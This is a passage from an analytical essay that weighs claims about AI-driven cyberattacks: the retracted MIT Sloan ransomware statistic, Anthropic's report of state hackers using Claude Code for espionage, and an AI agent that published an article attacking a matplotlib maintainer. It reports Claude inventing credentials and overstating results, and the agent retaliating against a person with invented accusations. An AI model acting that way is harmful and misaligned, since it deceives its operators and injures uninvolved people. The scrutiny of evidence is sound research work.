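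LameHug stole information and did not hold files to ransom, so it does not contradict ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware. But PromptLock was not the first AI-powered malware, because LameHug appeared earlier that summer.

The claim that LameHug was first can also be challenged. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' tools, calls it the first known malware to integrate AI directly into its attack workflow. But Raz and colleagues mention an earlier prototype, BlackMamba, which had an LLM write code for recording a victim's keystrokes while the program was running. MITRE can be right only if prototypes don't count, but ESET's description of PromptLock as ransomware depends on counting them.

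Narrowing the category also allows later attacks to count as firsts. In July 2026, *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reported on an attack called JADEPUFFER, which could be a first whether or not PromptLock was one.

### Where the 80% came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April, claimed that "In 2023 – 2024, AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of its four authors worked on cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other two worked at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The claim was in circulation in August 2025, and it was badly wrong if PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware known at that time.

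The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 out of 2,811 recorded incidents. Siegel and colleagues got the first number by adding up every attack they had recorded for eight gangs that they called "AI-enabled". They described the second number as the total of recorded ransomware events, but their own table of ten gangs gives the same total for 2024:

| Gang | Incidents in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
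|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** |

Ten gangs account for all 2,811 incidents, so the total excludes attacks by any other gang. Even Clop, which the paper describes as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware, is not included. The 80.83% is therefore eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, and it would not be the share of all ransomware attacks even if every label were correct. The table's heading also calls all ten gangs "AI-associated", including Play and Medusa, the two left out of the 80.83%. Counting them would make the share 100%.

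There are also smaller errors. The summary gives the period as 2023 to 2024, but the counts are for 2024 alone. One list swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which doesn't affect the sum.

The more serious problem is that Siegel and colleagues labelled whole gangs as using AI and counted all their attacks, without looking for AI in each one. LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta accounted for three-quarters of the 2,272 incidents, and the footnote for each cites a general advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with no quotation about AI. The footnote for Cactus cites a Darktrace article on how the company detected and stopped the gang's ransomware, and the one for DragonForce cites a page about an attack on one company. Akira's cites a web page warning that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about a year outside the study.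 Only Funksec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, has a source that is clearly about a gang already using AI, a report by the security company Check Point.

Good evidence that a gang used AI would not have shown that AI drove its attacks, since the gang might only have used a chatbot to translate its ransom notes. LockBit also leased its software to other criminals, so what its programmers did would reveal little about how any one customer broke into a company.

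The paper's examples suggest that it often counted ordinary automation as AI. It described WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread on their own across networks worldwide in 2017, as "AI-powered", and said the Emotet and Ryuk malware had "AI-like features". It included Clop for targeting business documents and avoiding system files, which a program can do with a list of file types and folders.

### The objections and the withdrawal

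The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the gangs. MIT Sloan then extended the claim to the attacks themselves in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025), whose post Security Boulevard syndicated that month, wrote that criminals were adopting AI faster than anyone had predicted. He linked to the paper, so his readers could have checked its method.

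Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported, and objected that it described almost every major gang as using AI "without any evidence". He said this was untrue of the gangs he followed, and that Emotet hadn't existed for years. In a longer post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he pointed out that the companies called in after attacks still find familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment at the edge of the network.

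His first objection is the best because anyone can confirm it from the footnotes. The evidence about causes is weaker than it looks, since it shows only how gangs get in, and a gang that enters with a stolen password might still use an LLM afterwards.

Marcus Hutchins, another researcher who tracks the gangs, focused on how the paper defined AI use. As he read the paper, a gang had "used AI" if it was known to have used AI for anything, and the authors never explained how they had established even that. He also wrote that several of the groups had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. This is a fair objection to the paper's examples, but it doesn't affect the percentage, since all eight gangs in the calculation had recorded attacks in 2024.

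MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine called this a retraction, though the school's wording was milder. Michael Siegel, the lead author, said the team was working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. He did not defend the 80% figure in the remarks TechRadar quoted, and by calling for a way to measure AI use, he came close to conceding that the paper had none.

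The 80% figure could be checked without a gang's files or a police inquiry, because the calculations and footnotes were in the paper. Yet it lasted for months, while the mistake about PromptLock lasted about a week. ESET had published samples that the NYU team could recognise as its own work, and the team had good reason to claim it. Nobody behind the working paper had a similar reason to point out its faults, so the correction came only when an outsider with the right knowledge read past the headline.

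The withdrawal did not establish how much ransomware in 2024 involved AI. Beaumont and Hutchins based their denials on their own observations of gangs, which outsiders cannot check. On 3 November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent, and called it the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Bitdefender sees only its own cases, and a gang might use AI in ways that leave no trace. But if AI had been driving 80% of attacks two years earlier, Bitdefender would very likely have investigated even a partly AI-run attack sooner.

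## Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage, November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The claim soon reached the US Congress. Anthropic gave no calculation for the percentage, whereas the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware had at least given the numbers behind its similar figure of 80%.

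Anthropic was in a better position to know what had happened than Darktrace or the UN Panel had been, because the attackers had used its service and it held the records of their sessions. But it published none of those records, so people have since argued mostly about how far to trust its description of them.

### The claim and its wording

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page report on an operation the company detected in mid-September. The company calls the attackers GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". They targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name the targets. It wrote that its investigation had "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

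Some journalists misreported this, either overstating or understating the attack's success. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying the group had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but that was the number of targets. The German outlet heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said the attack had ultimately been prevented.

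In Anthropic's account, Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected usernames and passwords. Where it got in, it searched databases, sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and wrote up what it had done.

Anthropic worded its claim that the attack was a first in several ways. The report's title refers to the first "reported" campaign of its kind. In the text, Anthropic wrote that it believed this was the first documented "cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale". It also wrote, without "we believe", that this was the first documented case of an AI agent getting into "confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection". In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic described a "large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention".

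The word "documented" limits Anthropic's claim to the public record, while "largely" and "substantial" allow for some human involvement. "At scale" helps to exclude LameHug, the malware that had used an LLM against Ukrainian government bodies that July. Anthropic also had to distinguish the case from the data thefts carried out with Claude that it had reported in August, and did so by saying that people were still directing the work in the earlier case.

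Anthropic corrected the summary on 14 November, within a day of publishing it. It changed the claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. The full report has the lower rate, so whoever wrote the summary probably misread it.

The mistake matters more because Anthropic treated speed as proof, writing that the tempo of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests a second is still too fast for one person typing, but the rate doesn't show whether a script, Claude or a person chose the requests.

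Anthropic also admitted that Claude had been unreliable. The model often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, Google claimed to have found such attacks.

Given this admission, a session in which Claude announced a successful break-in would not prove that one had happened. Yun and colleagues make the same distinction between what an agent did and what it wrote about it. The word "validated" implies that Anthropic confirmed the handful of successes in some other way, but the company did not say how.

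### The decisions people kept

People chose the targets. According to Anthropic, they also approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. In the summary, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

Two examples in Anthropic's report illustrate how people and Claude divided the work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database and the person spent five to twenty minutes. In the first example, the person gave approval after Claude had tested that its code would work, so much of the attack was over before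 anyone was asked to authorise it.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described a larger human role to CyberScoop. He said people had built the framework, the software that fed tasks to Claude, connected it to hacking tools and collected the results, and that building it was "the hardest part of this entire system". An operator then entered a target and clicked a button. After the first survey of a target, a person had to review Claude's work before it went on to the next step. Klein said this was why Anthropic had called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

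Anthropic claimed that AI carried out a certain proportion of the attack. It never claimed that no human directed the attack, which is the third of the five parts of a claim.

### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic has used the figure of 80 to 90% in at least four ways. According to the report, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", a term that excludes strategic decisions, but according to the web summary it performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign", which includes them. Logan Graham heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In December he told Congress that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the work that people previously had to do, and in his written statement he applied the same figure to the campaign's "tasks".

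These could be very different quantities. In a hypothetical operation of 100 actions, Claude takes 90 and a person takes ten. Six of the person's actions are routine checks, and the other four are choices about which organisation to attack, whether to break in, whether to use the stolen passwords and what to copy out. The table gives Claude's share under different ways of counting. The rows on time use the longest times from Anthropic's two examples, which add up to ten hours for Claude and half an hour for the person. The 80 hours for building the framework are invented.

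| What is counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| All actions, if Claude also tries 100 passwords that fail | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Choices that fix the target, the break-in and the exit | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Hours spent on one target | 10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Hours on one target, plus building the framework | 10 | 80.5 | 11% |
| Hours on 30 such targets, plus building the framework | 300 | 95 | 76% |

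Every row correctly describes the same way of working. The second is higher than the first only because Claude failed more often. In the last two rows, the share rises from 11% to 76% because the attackers use their framework on more targets, although Claude is no more independent. This scale is a real advantage for the attackers, and probably the one that should worry defenders most. The third row comes closest to what most people would mean by asking whether a human was in charge.

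Anthropic wrote that it based its published range for Claude's share of the work on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gave no counts. Claude's share of the time in the company's two examples was between 86% and 99%, mostly above that range. Anthropic may therefore have counted something other than time, or included human work that the examples omit. Graham's written statement also gives a "preliminary estimate" that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. That would make Claude's share ten parts in eleven, or 91%, which is close to the published range, but it is an estimate of labour saved rather than a count of what Claude did.

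Dividing the work between AI and people is also difficult because some of it belonged to neither. Anthropic said the framework's own logic kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of different sessions. If that logic was ordinary code written by a person, then some of the work that no human did at the time wasn't decided by Claude either. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, former CISA director Jen Easterly made the related point that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up and which could have been done with standard tools.

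### No indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont, who had attacked the 80% ransomware figure, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", he wrote. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes him as saying the omission "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out".

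Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without published indicators, an organisation could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked it too. As an example of better practice, he cited CISA, which had recently joined agencies in other countries to publish detailed indicators of Chinese espionage. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* cited an October report by the security company Volexity, which included indicators, on hackers with suspected links to China who it believed were using LLMs.

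Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. He told CyberScoop that the company had not wanted to give them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI labs. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

Private sharing partly answers the objection, since it may have helped some defenders. But it doesn't help anyone else check the claim, because neither Klein nor Graham named a recipient who could be asked. Indicators would still have settled less than the critics implied, since they can help confirm a break-in but are weak evidence that AI carried it out. Easterly asked for more useful evidence, including prompts, code samples and failures.

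Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives indicators for several groups, including a Russian espionage operation, but not for GTG-1002.

### Whether Claude could have done it

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. He told Ars Technica (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025) that he refused to believe attackers could get these models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave the attackers "what they want 90% of the time" when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

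This misreads the 90% figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how much of it succeeded. Anthropic also said that Claude frequently reported successes that hadn't happened, and that most of the targets kept the attackers out. This account is quite close to Tentler's own experience of the models.

That experience was also too little support for his disbelief. Murray, who shared some of the doubt about reliability, thought many steps in an intrusion were similar enough to programming for Claude Code to manage them. CyberScoop noted that a tool from the start-up XBOW had already topped the rankings at companies that pay people to report security flaws. In December, Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, told Congress about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. In its September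 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had executed or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This evidence doesn't show what Claude did in September 2025, but it greatly weakens the argument that Claude was incapable of such an operation.

A more careful objection is that Claude took part but did less than Anthropic claimed. Three academics gave their views in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model", in which AI worked under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure because linking complex phases of an attack without human checks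 was still difficult. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, took the claim most seriously. He thought the attack was new because the AI had largely coordinated it, with people assisting.

Mitrokotsa's description is hard to distinguish from Klein's. In both, people build or direct the system and check the results at important points, while Claude does the work in between. Whether that counts as an AI attack with human supervision or a human attack with very good automation depends on which row of the table one uses. Session logs, even with the victims' names removed, would at least show how often people stepped in and what they changed.

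### The case for China

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company's report did not explain how it had identified the hackers. On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, condemned "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Lin was right that the accusation came without published evidence, but Beijing would probably have said the same thing whether or not the accusation was true, so his denial is only weak evidence that it was false.

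Anthropic gave its reasons later. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham gave Congress a similar list, which included the operators' lunch breaks and technical evidence from the network the group had used to hide its location.

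The working hours are weak evidence, as they were in CrowdStrike's Russian case, and Singapore and the Philippines share China's time zone. The holiday would narrow the possibilities, but neither man said which holiday it was. An overlap with the servers of known Chinese groups would be much better evidence, but Anthropic has not shown one publicly, and Klein said he could not reveal everything.

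The lunch breaks also raise a small doubt about the claim of autonomy. If Claude worked for hours between approvals, it should have kept working while its operator was out. Perhaps it did, and only the typed instructions paused, which would make the two claims consistent. But if all activity stopped at lunchtime and at six o'clock, the agents depended on people more than "80 to 90%" suggests. A chart of requests by hour, with the human instructions marked, would show which happened without identifying any victim.

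Other critics wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American product. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why, "if China is doing so well in the AI race", its hackers needed Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in their position she would have built something privately, where no American company could watch. She concluded that the hackers had wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message.

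That is possible, but Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, which is that the operators used an American model because it was the best available. They also went to some trouble to hide their location, which would be odd if they wanted to be noticed. The September 2026 report describes another group, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking members used Claude for espionage and targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic thought they probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university there, one of whom had been an intern at a Chinese security company. If this account is right, Chinese hackers did not need a geopolitical reason to choose Claude. The attribution is also much more specific than anything Anthropic has published about GTG-1002.

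### Motives and old tools

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives for publishing the report. When the US senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about it, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models (those anyone can download) out of existence. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, he also shared a post by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Anthropic's model Claude whether the report contained any evidence.

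Others suspected the report was a sales pitch. The security researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff". Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, wrote that the rule for selling AI was "the more apocalyptic the better", and that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model advertised Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic had something to gain. It used the case to argue that its models were essential for defence, and Graham used it in Congress to support government testing of AI models, more sharing of intelligence about attackers and limits on China's access to advanced chips. But those proposals would not ban open models, and LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released models for anyone to download. Anthropic also disclosed facts that a pure advertisement would have left out, including that spies had used its product to get into government agencies,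 that they had escaped notice long enough to launch their campaign, and that the product had invented results. LeCun did not identify any false statement in the report.

Beaumont also complained that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica compared Claude's contribution to Metasploit's, a collection of hacking programs that people have used for decades without attacks becoming much more serious. It also asked what use the automation was if only a few of about 30 attempts succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody can say whether they would have, because there was no comparable campaign without AI.

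Before anyone else raised the point, Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source programs that security testers already use. Graham also told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The disagreement is over whether this makes the case less important. Beaumont thought it did, because existing defences would catch existing tools, while Anthropic argued that many other groups could copy an attack that needs only free software and a subscription.

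Anthropic's later evidence supports its prediction. In September 2026 it wrote that the way of working it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that people could now download software that reproduced much of the framework. The Russian operation in the same report used AI to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, which makes existing detections less reliable.

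Murray took a position between the two camps. He thought the missing details left outsiders guessing and that the described uses of Claude were not especially surprising. He was wary of any suggestion that the attackers had got more reliable work out of Claude than its ordinary users did. But he did not think the report was invented, and he warned defenders against assuming that AI hacking would stay as unimpressive as some people found it. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a similar view in The Star. He said the attack showed that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI, though "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

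### What Congress and others added

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic on 26 November asking it to testify. The letter introduced its facts with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was more cautious than the company had been. Its headline called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is a fair summary of what Klein had described.

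That caution was gone by the hearing on 17 December (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the case showed that attacks could run "with little to no human interaction". Representative Seth Magaziner said that China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Coates wrote that the targets were "across the United States". Anthropic's report places no target in the United States, and Graham's written statement refers to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, but the speakers cited no source for this other than Anthropic.

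Graham testified under oath, so lying would have been riskier, but he was still not a second source. He added that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when an automated system raised an alarm and people investigated. When asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, he said he was not familiar with the specifics. Nobody at the hearing asked him which organisations had been breached, whether any of them had confirmed it, or how Anthropic had calculated the 80 to 90%. Magaziner and another member, Shri Thanedar, criticised President Trump's decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China, and Magaziner used the attack as an argument against it.

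Reference works have recorded the case without adding evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, which also lists LameHug, follows the company's account in its entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* but describes the attackers as having a "likely China nexus". The AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly" in its listing. Anthropic's own wording has also varied. In November it attributed the campaign to a "Chinese state-sponsored group", in his testimony Graham said the group was sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, and in September 2026 the company referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It may not have meant "suspected" to weaken the claim, since it uses the word for other state groups in the same report.

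That report covers activity from December 2025 onwards, so it contains no new evidence about the September 2025 attack. In it, Anthropic wrote that its identification of the Russian group was consistent with public reporting linking the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, and that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. Readers can therefore compare two companies' accounts of that operation. But no other company has published a comparable account of GTG-1002 from its own observations, and no victim or government is known to have confirmed an intrusion.

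Anthropic is therefore still the only source for the break-ins, Claude's part in them, the link to China and the extent of human control, although its own account is enough to rule out an attack that nobody directed. Others can check only the claim to be first, because it concerns the public record. The critics did not produce an earlier documented case that met all of Anthropic's qualifiers, and the Volexity report that The Stack mentioned described hackers assisted by LLMs. The victims could speak about the other claims without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations, so at least a handful of them should know whether somebody broke in.

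## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer's reputation, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. He reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking him because he had rejected its code. Here the victim made the claim and published almost everything he knew, whereas in the espionage case three months earlier, an AI company made the claim and the victims stayed anonymous. Anyone could confirm that the article existed, but people disagreed about whether a person had ordered it.

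### The rejected code

Matplotlib's volunteers work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. The proposal, copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited Shambaugh's own tests, in which the change cut running time by 24 to 36%. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Rathbun was an AI agent, according to its website. He had written up the task and reserved it for beginners to learn from, and matplotlib required a human who understood the code to be involved in every contribution.

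The account replied with a link to an article on its blog, dated 11 February and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, the last because he had made similar speed improvements himself. It also presented invented details as facts. The account wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" beside the link, in a comment that Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the next day. The account apologised in a later post. The maintainers eventually decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, regardless of who had written it.

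### A first that depends on autonomy

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, called the incident "a first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that the people responsible for an AI system did not want. Further down, he wrote more cautiously that he did not know of an earlier incident in this category. The closest precedent Willison mentioned was from December, when a project called AI Village wasted well-known programmers' time with unrequested "acts of kindness" but did not attack anybody.

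If a person told the agent to write the article, the case is harassment by a person using a new tool. Shambaugh argued in his second post that this would be just as alarming, because one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people. That is a good reason to worry either way, but it doesn't support the original claim that the agent acted on its own.

At first, his evidence that the agent had acted on its own was mostly about the software. Rathbun appeared to run on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own computers. Users give an agent a personality and often leave it alone for days, so he concluded that "more than likely" nobody had told this one to attack him. But what OpenClaw users generally do is weak evidence of what one user did.

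### What the public record could show

Willison thought the article looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce by itself, but added that it was "trivial" for a person to prompt an agent to do this. Daniel Feenberg, a reader, commented on Schneier's post about the story, *Malicious AI* (2026), that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* called it irresponsible to take such an extraordinary story at face value, and said it would probably turn out to involve both generated text and human intervention.

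Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* gave a more specific reason for doubt. Before the attack, the agent's blog had published a post called "Today's Topic" that was only a template, with blanks such as "[topic]" and "[interesting finding]". Gizmodo inferred that somebody had told the agent to churn out excited blog posts. The template is fair evidence that somebody wanted a blog, but it contains nothing about Shambaugh or attacking people.

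Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that it published the article eight hours in. He also tried to work out the operator's time zone from the hours of activity, but much of it was replies to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

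A 59-hour stretch makes it very unlikely that one person did everything by hand. But someone could have ordered the article in a single private message, which would have left no trace on GitHub. The article's text and timing can't show whether the agent received such a message. In a March interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh accepted that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time, but not for all of it.

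### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator in a post on the agent's blog. The post showed that its writer controlled the blog, which is close to the proof of ownership Shambaugh had asked for.

In a statement that Shambaugh quoted at length, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders and blog often, so Gizmodo had been right that somebody told the agent to blog. After that, the operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".

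The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The denial, as Shambaugh reproduced it, includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is almost certainly missing, because the statements on either side begin "I did not". Shambaugh treated the whole passage as a denial. When the agent reported that people were objecting, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for another six days.

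The statement included the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent could edit. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was, since it contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

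The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the file looks human-written, including "Your a scientific programming God!" and a misspelt "ammendment". So even an honest operator could not have said how much of the agent's combativeness came from a person. If the operator wrote the line about bullying, the agent was following a very general human instruction when it wrote the article, much as the Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been following their programming.

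The confession is believable partly because it embarrasses the operator, who admitted to barely supervising an agent that was publishing under its own name and dealing with strangers. But someone who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to confess to carelessness instead. Colonel Hamilton retracted his drone story under his own name, and Anthropic's Logan Graham testified to Congress under oath, but the operator was anonymous and would have risked very little by lying.

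The agent's stored records might have confirmed the account of events, but the operator deleted its virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, so the deletion may not have been an attempt to hide anything. He had also asked GitHub to keep the agent's GitHub account online as a public record, but that record never included the private messages.

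### Shambaugh's odds

After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the article without anyone ordering or approving it. He gave a 20% chance that the operator had ordered the article, or had foreseen and approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person had written it or prompted a chatbot by hand. He had not published any odds before the operator came forward, so it is hard to tell how much the statement changed his view. His post still opened by stating that an agent "autonomously wrote and published" the article, although he gave a 25% chance to other explanations.

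The low figure for a human impostor seems reasonable. Besides the 59 hours of activity, the account had published two posts of about 1,000 words each, one after the other, faster than a person could have researched and written them. Their style was typical of an LLM, whereas the operator's statement rambled and contained spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. In favor of a hoax, Shambaugh noted that nothing like this had happened before, which makes a hoax more likely. He also cited a Tsinghua University study estimating that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots, though he wasn't sure whether that included people who prompted real agents.

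It is much harder to choose between the other two possibilities, because an AI would have written the text in both. Some of the evidence Shambaugh listed for autonomy is weaker than it looks:

- The personality file in the operator's statement matched the one the agent had posted, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could publish on the agent's blog, so the two copies are not independent.
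- The agent had written on GitHub that its operator corrected it only after the incident. In his third post, Shambaugh had called that comment confused and advised against relying on it, since the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.
- The article stayed up after the apology, which he took as a sign that no operator was present. By the operator's own account, though, the agent had reported the complaints and received a reply.

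He also argued that a troll would not have apologised and left everyone else alone, though a troll alarmed by the reaction might have done both. His best argument is that staging a quarrel over a small code change would have been an odd way to seek attention, because nobody had much reason to expect it to become famous. Somebody did create a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, but he thought the creators were probably outsiders trying to make money.

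One of Shambaugh's readers, Évelyne, drew the opposite conclusion from the agent's writing. She thought the article's tone differed too much from the rest of the blog, and suspected that a person was using the agent to play a character. Shambaugh settled on the explanation that the agent was "primed for drama" by its personality file and that its operator was too interested in the result to stop it. That is probably the best reading of the evidence, but his 75% figure is a judgment, and most of the case against the explanation he put at 20% depends on the operator's word.

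### When the evidence is all text

After a break-in, investigators can check an agent's version of events against other evidence, such as whether a stolen password worked. In this case the article was the attack. The apology, the agent's comments, the personality file and the operator's statement were also texts, and they came from accounts that the operator had set up or could use. Outsiders learned more of the story from each new document, but none of the documents was an independent source.

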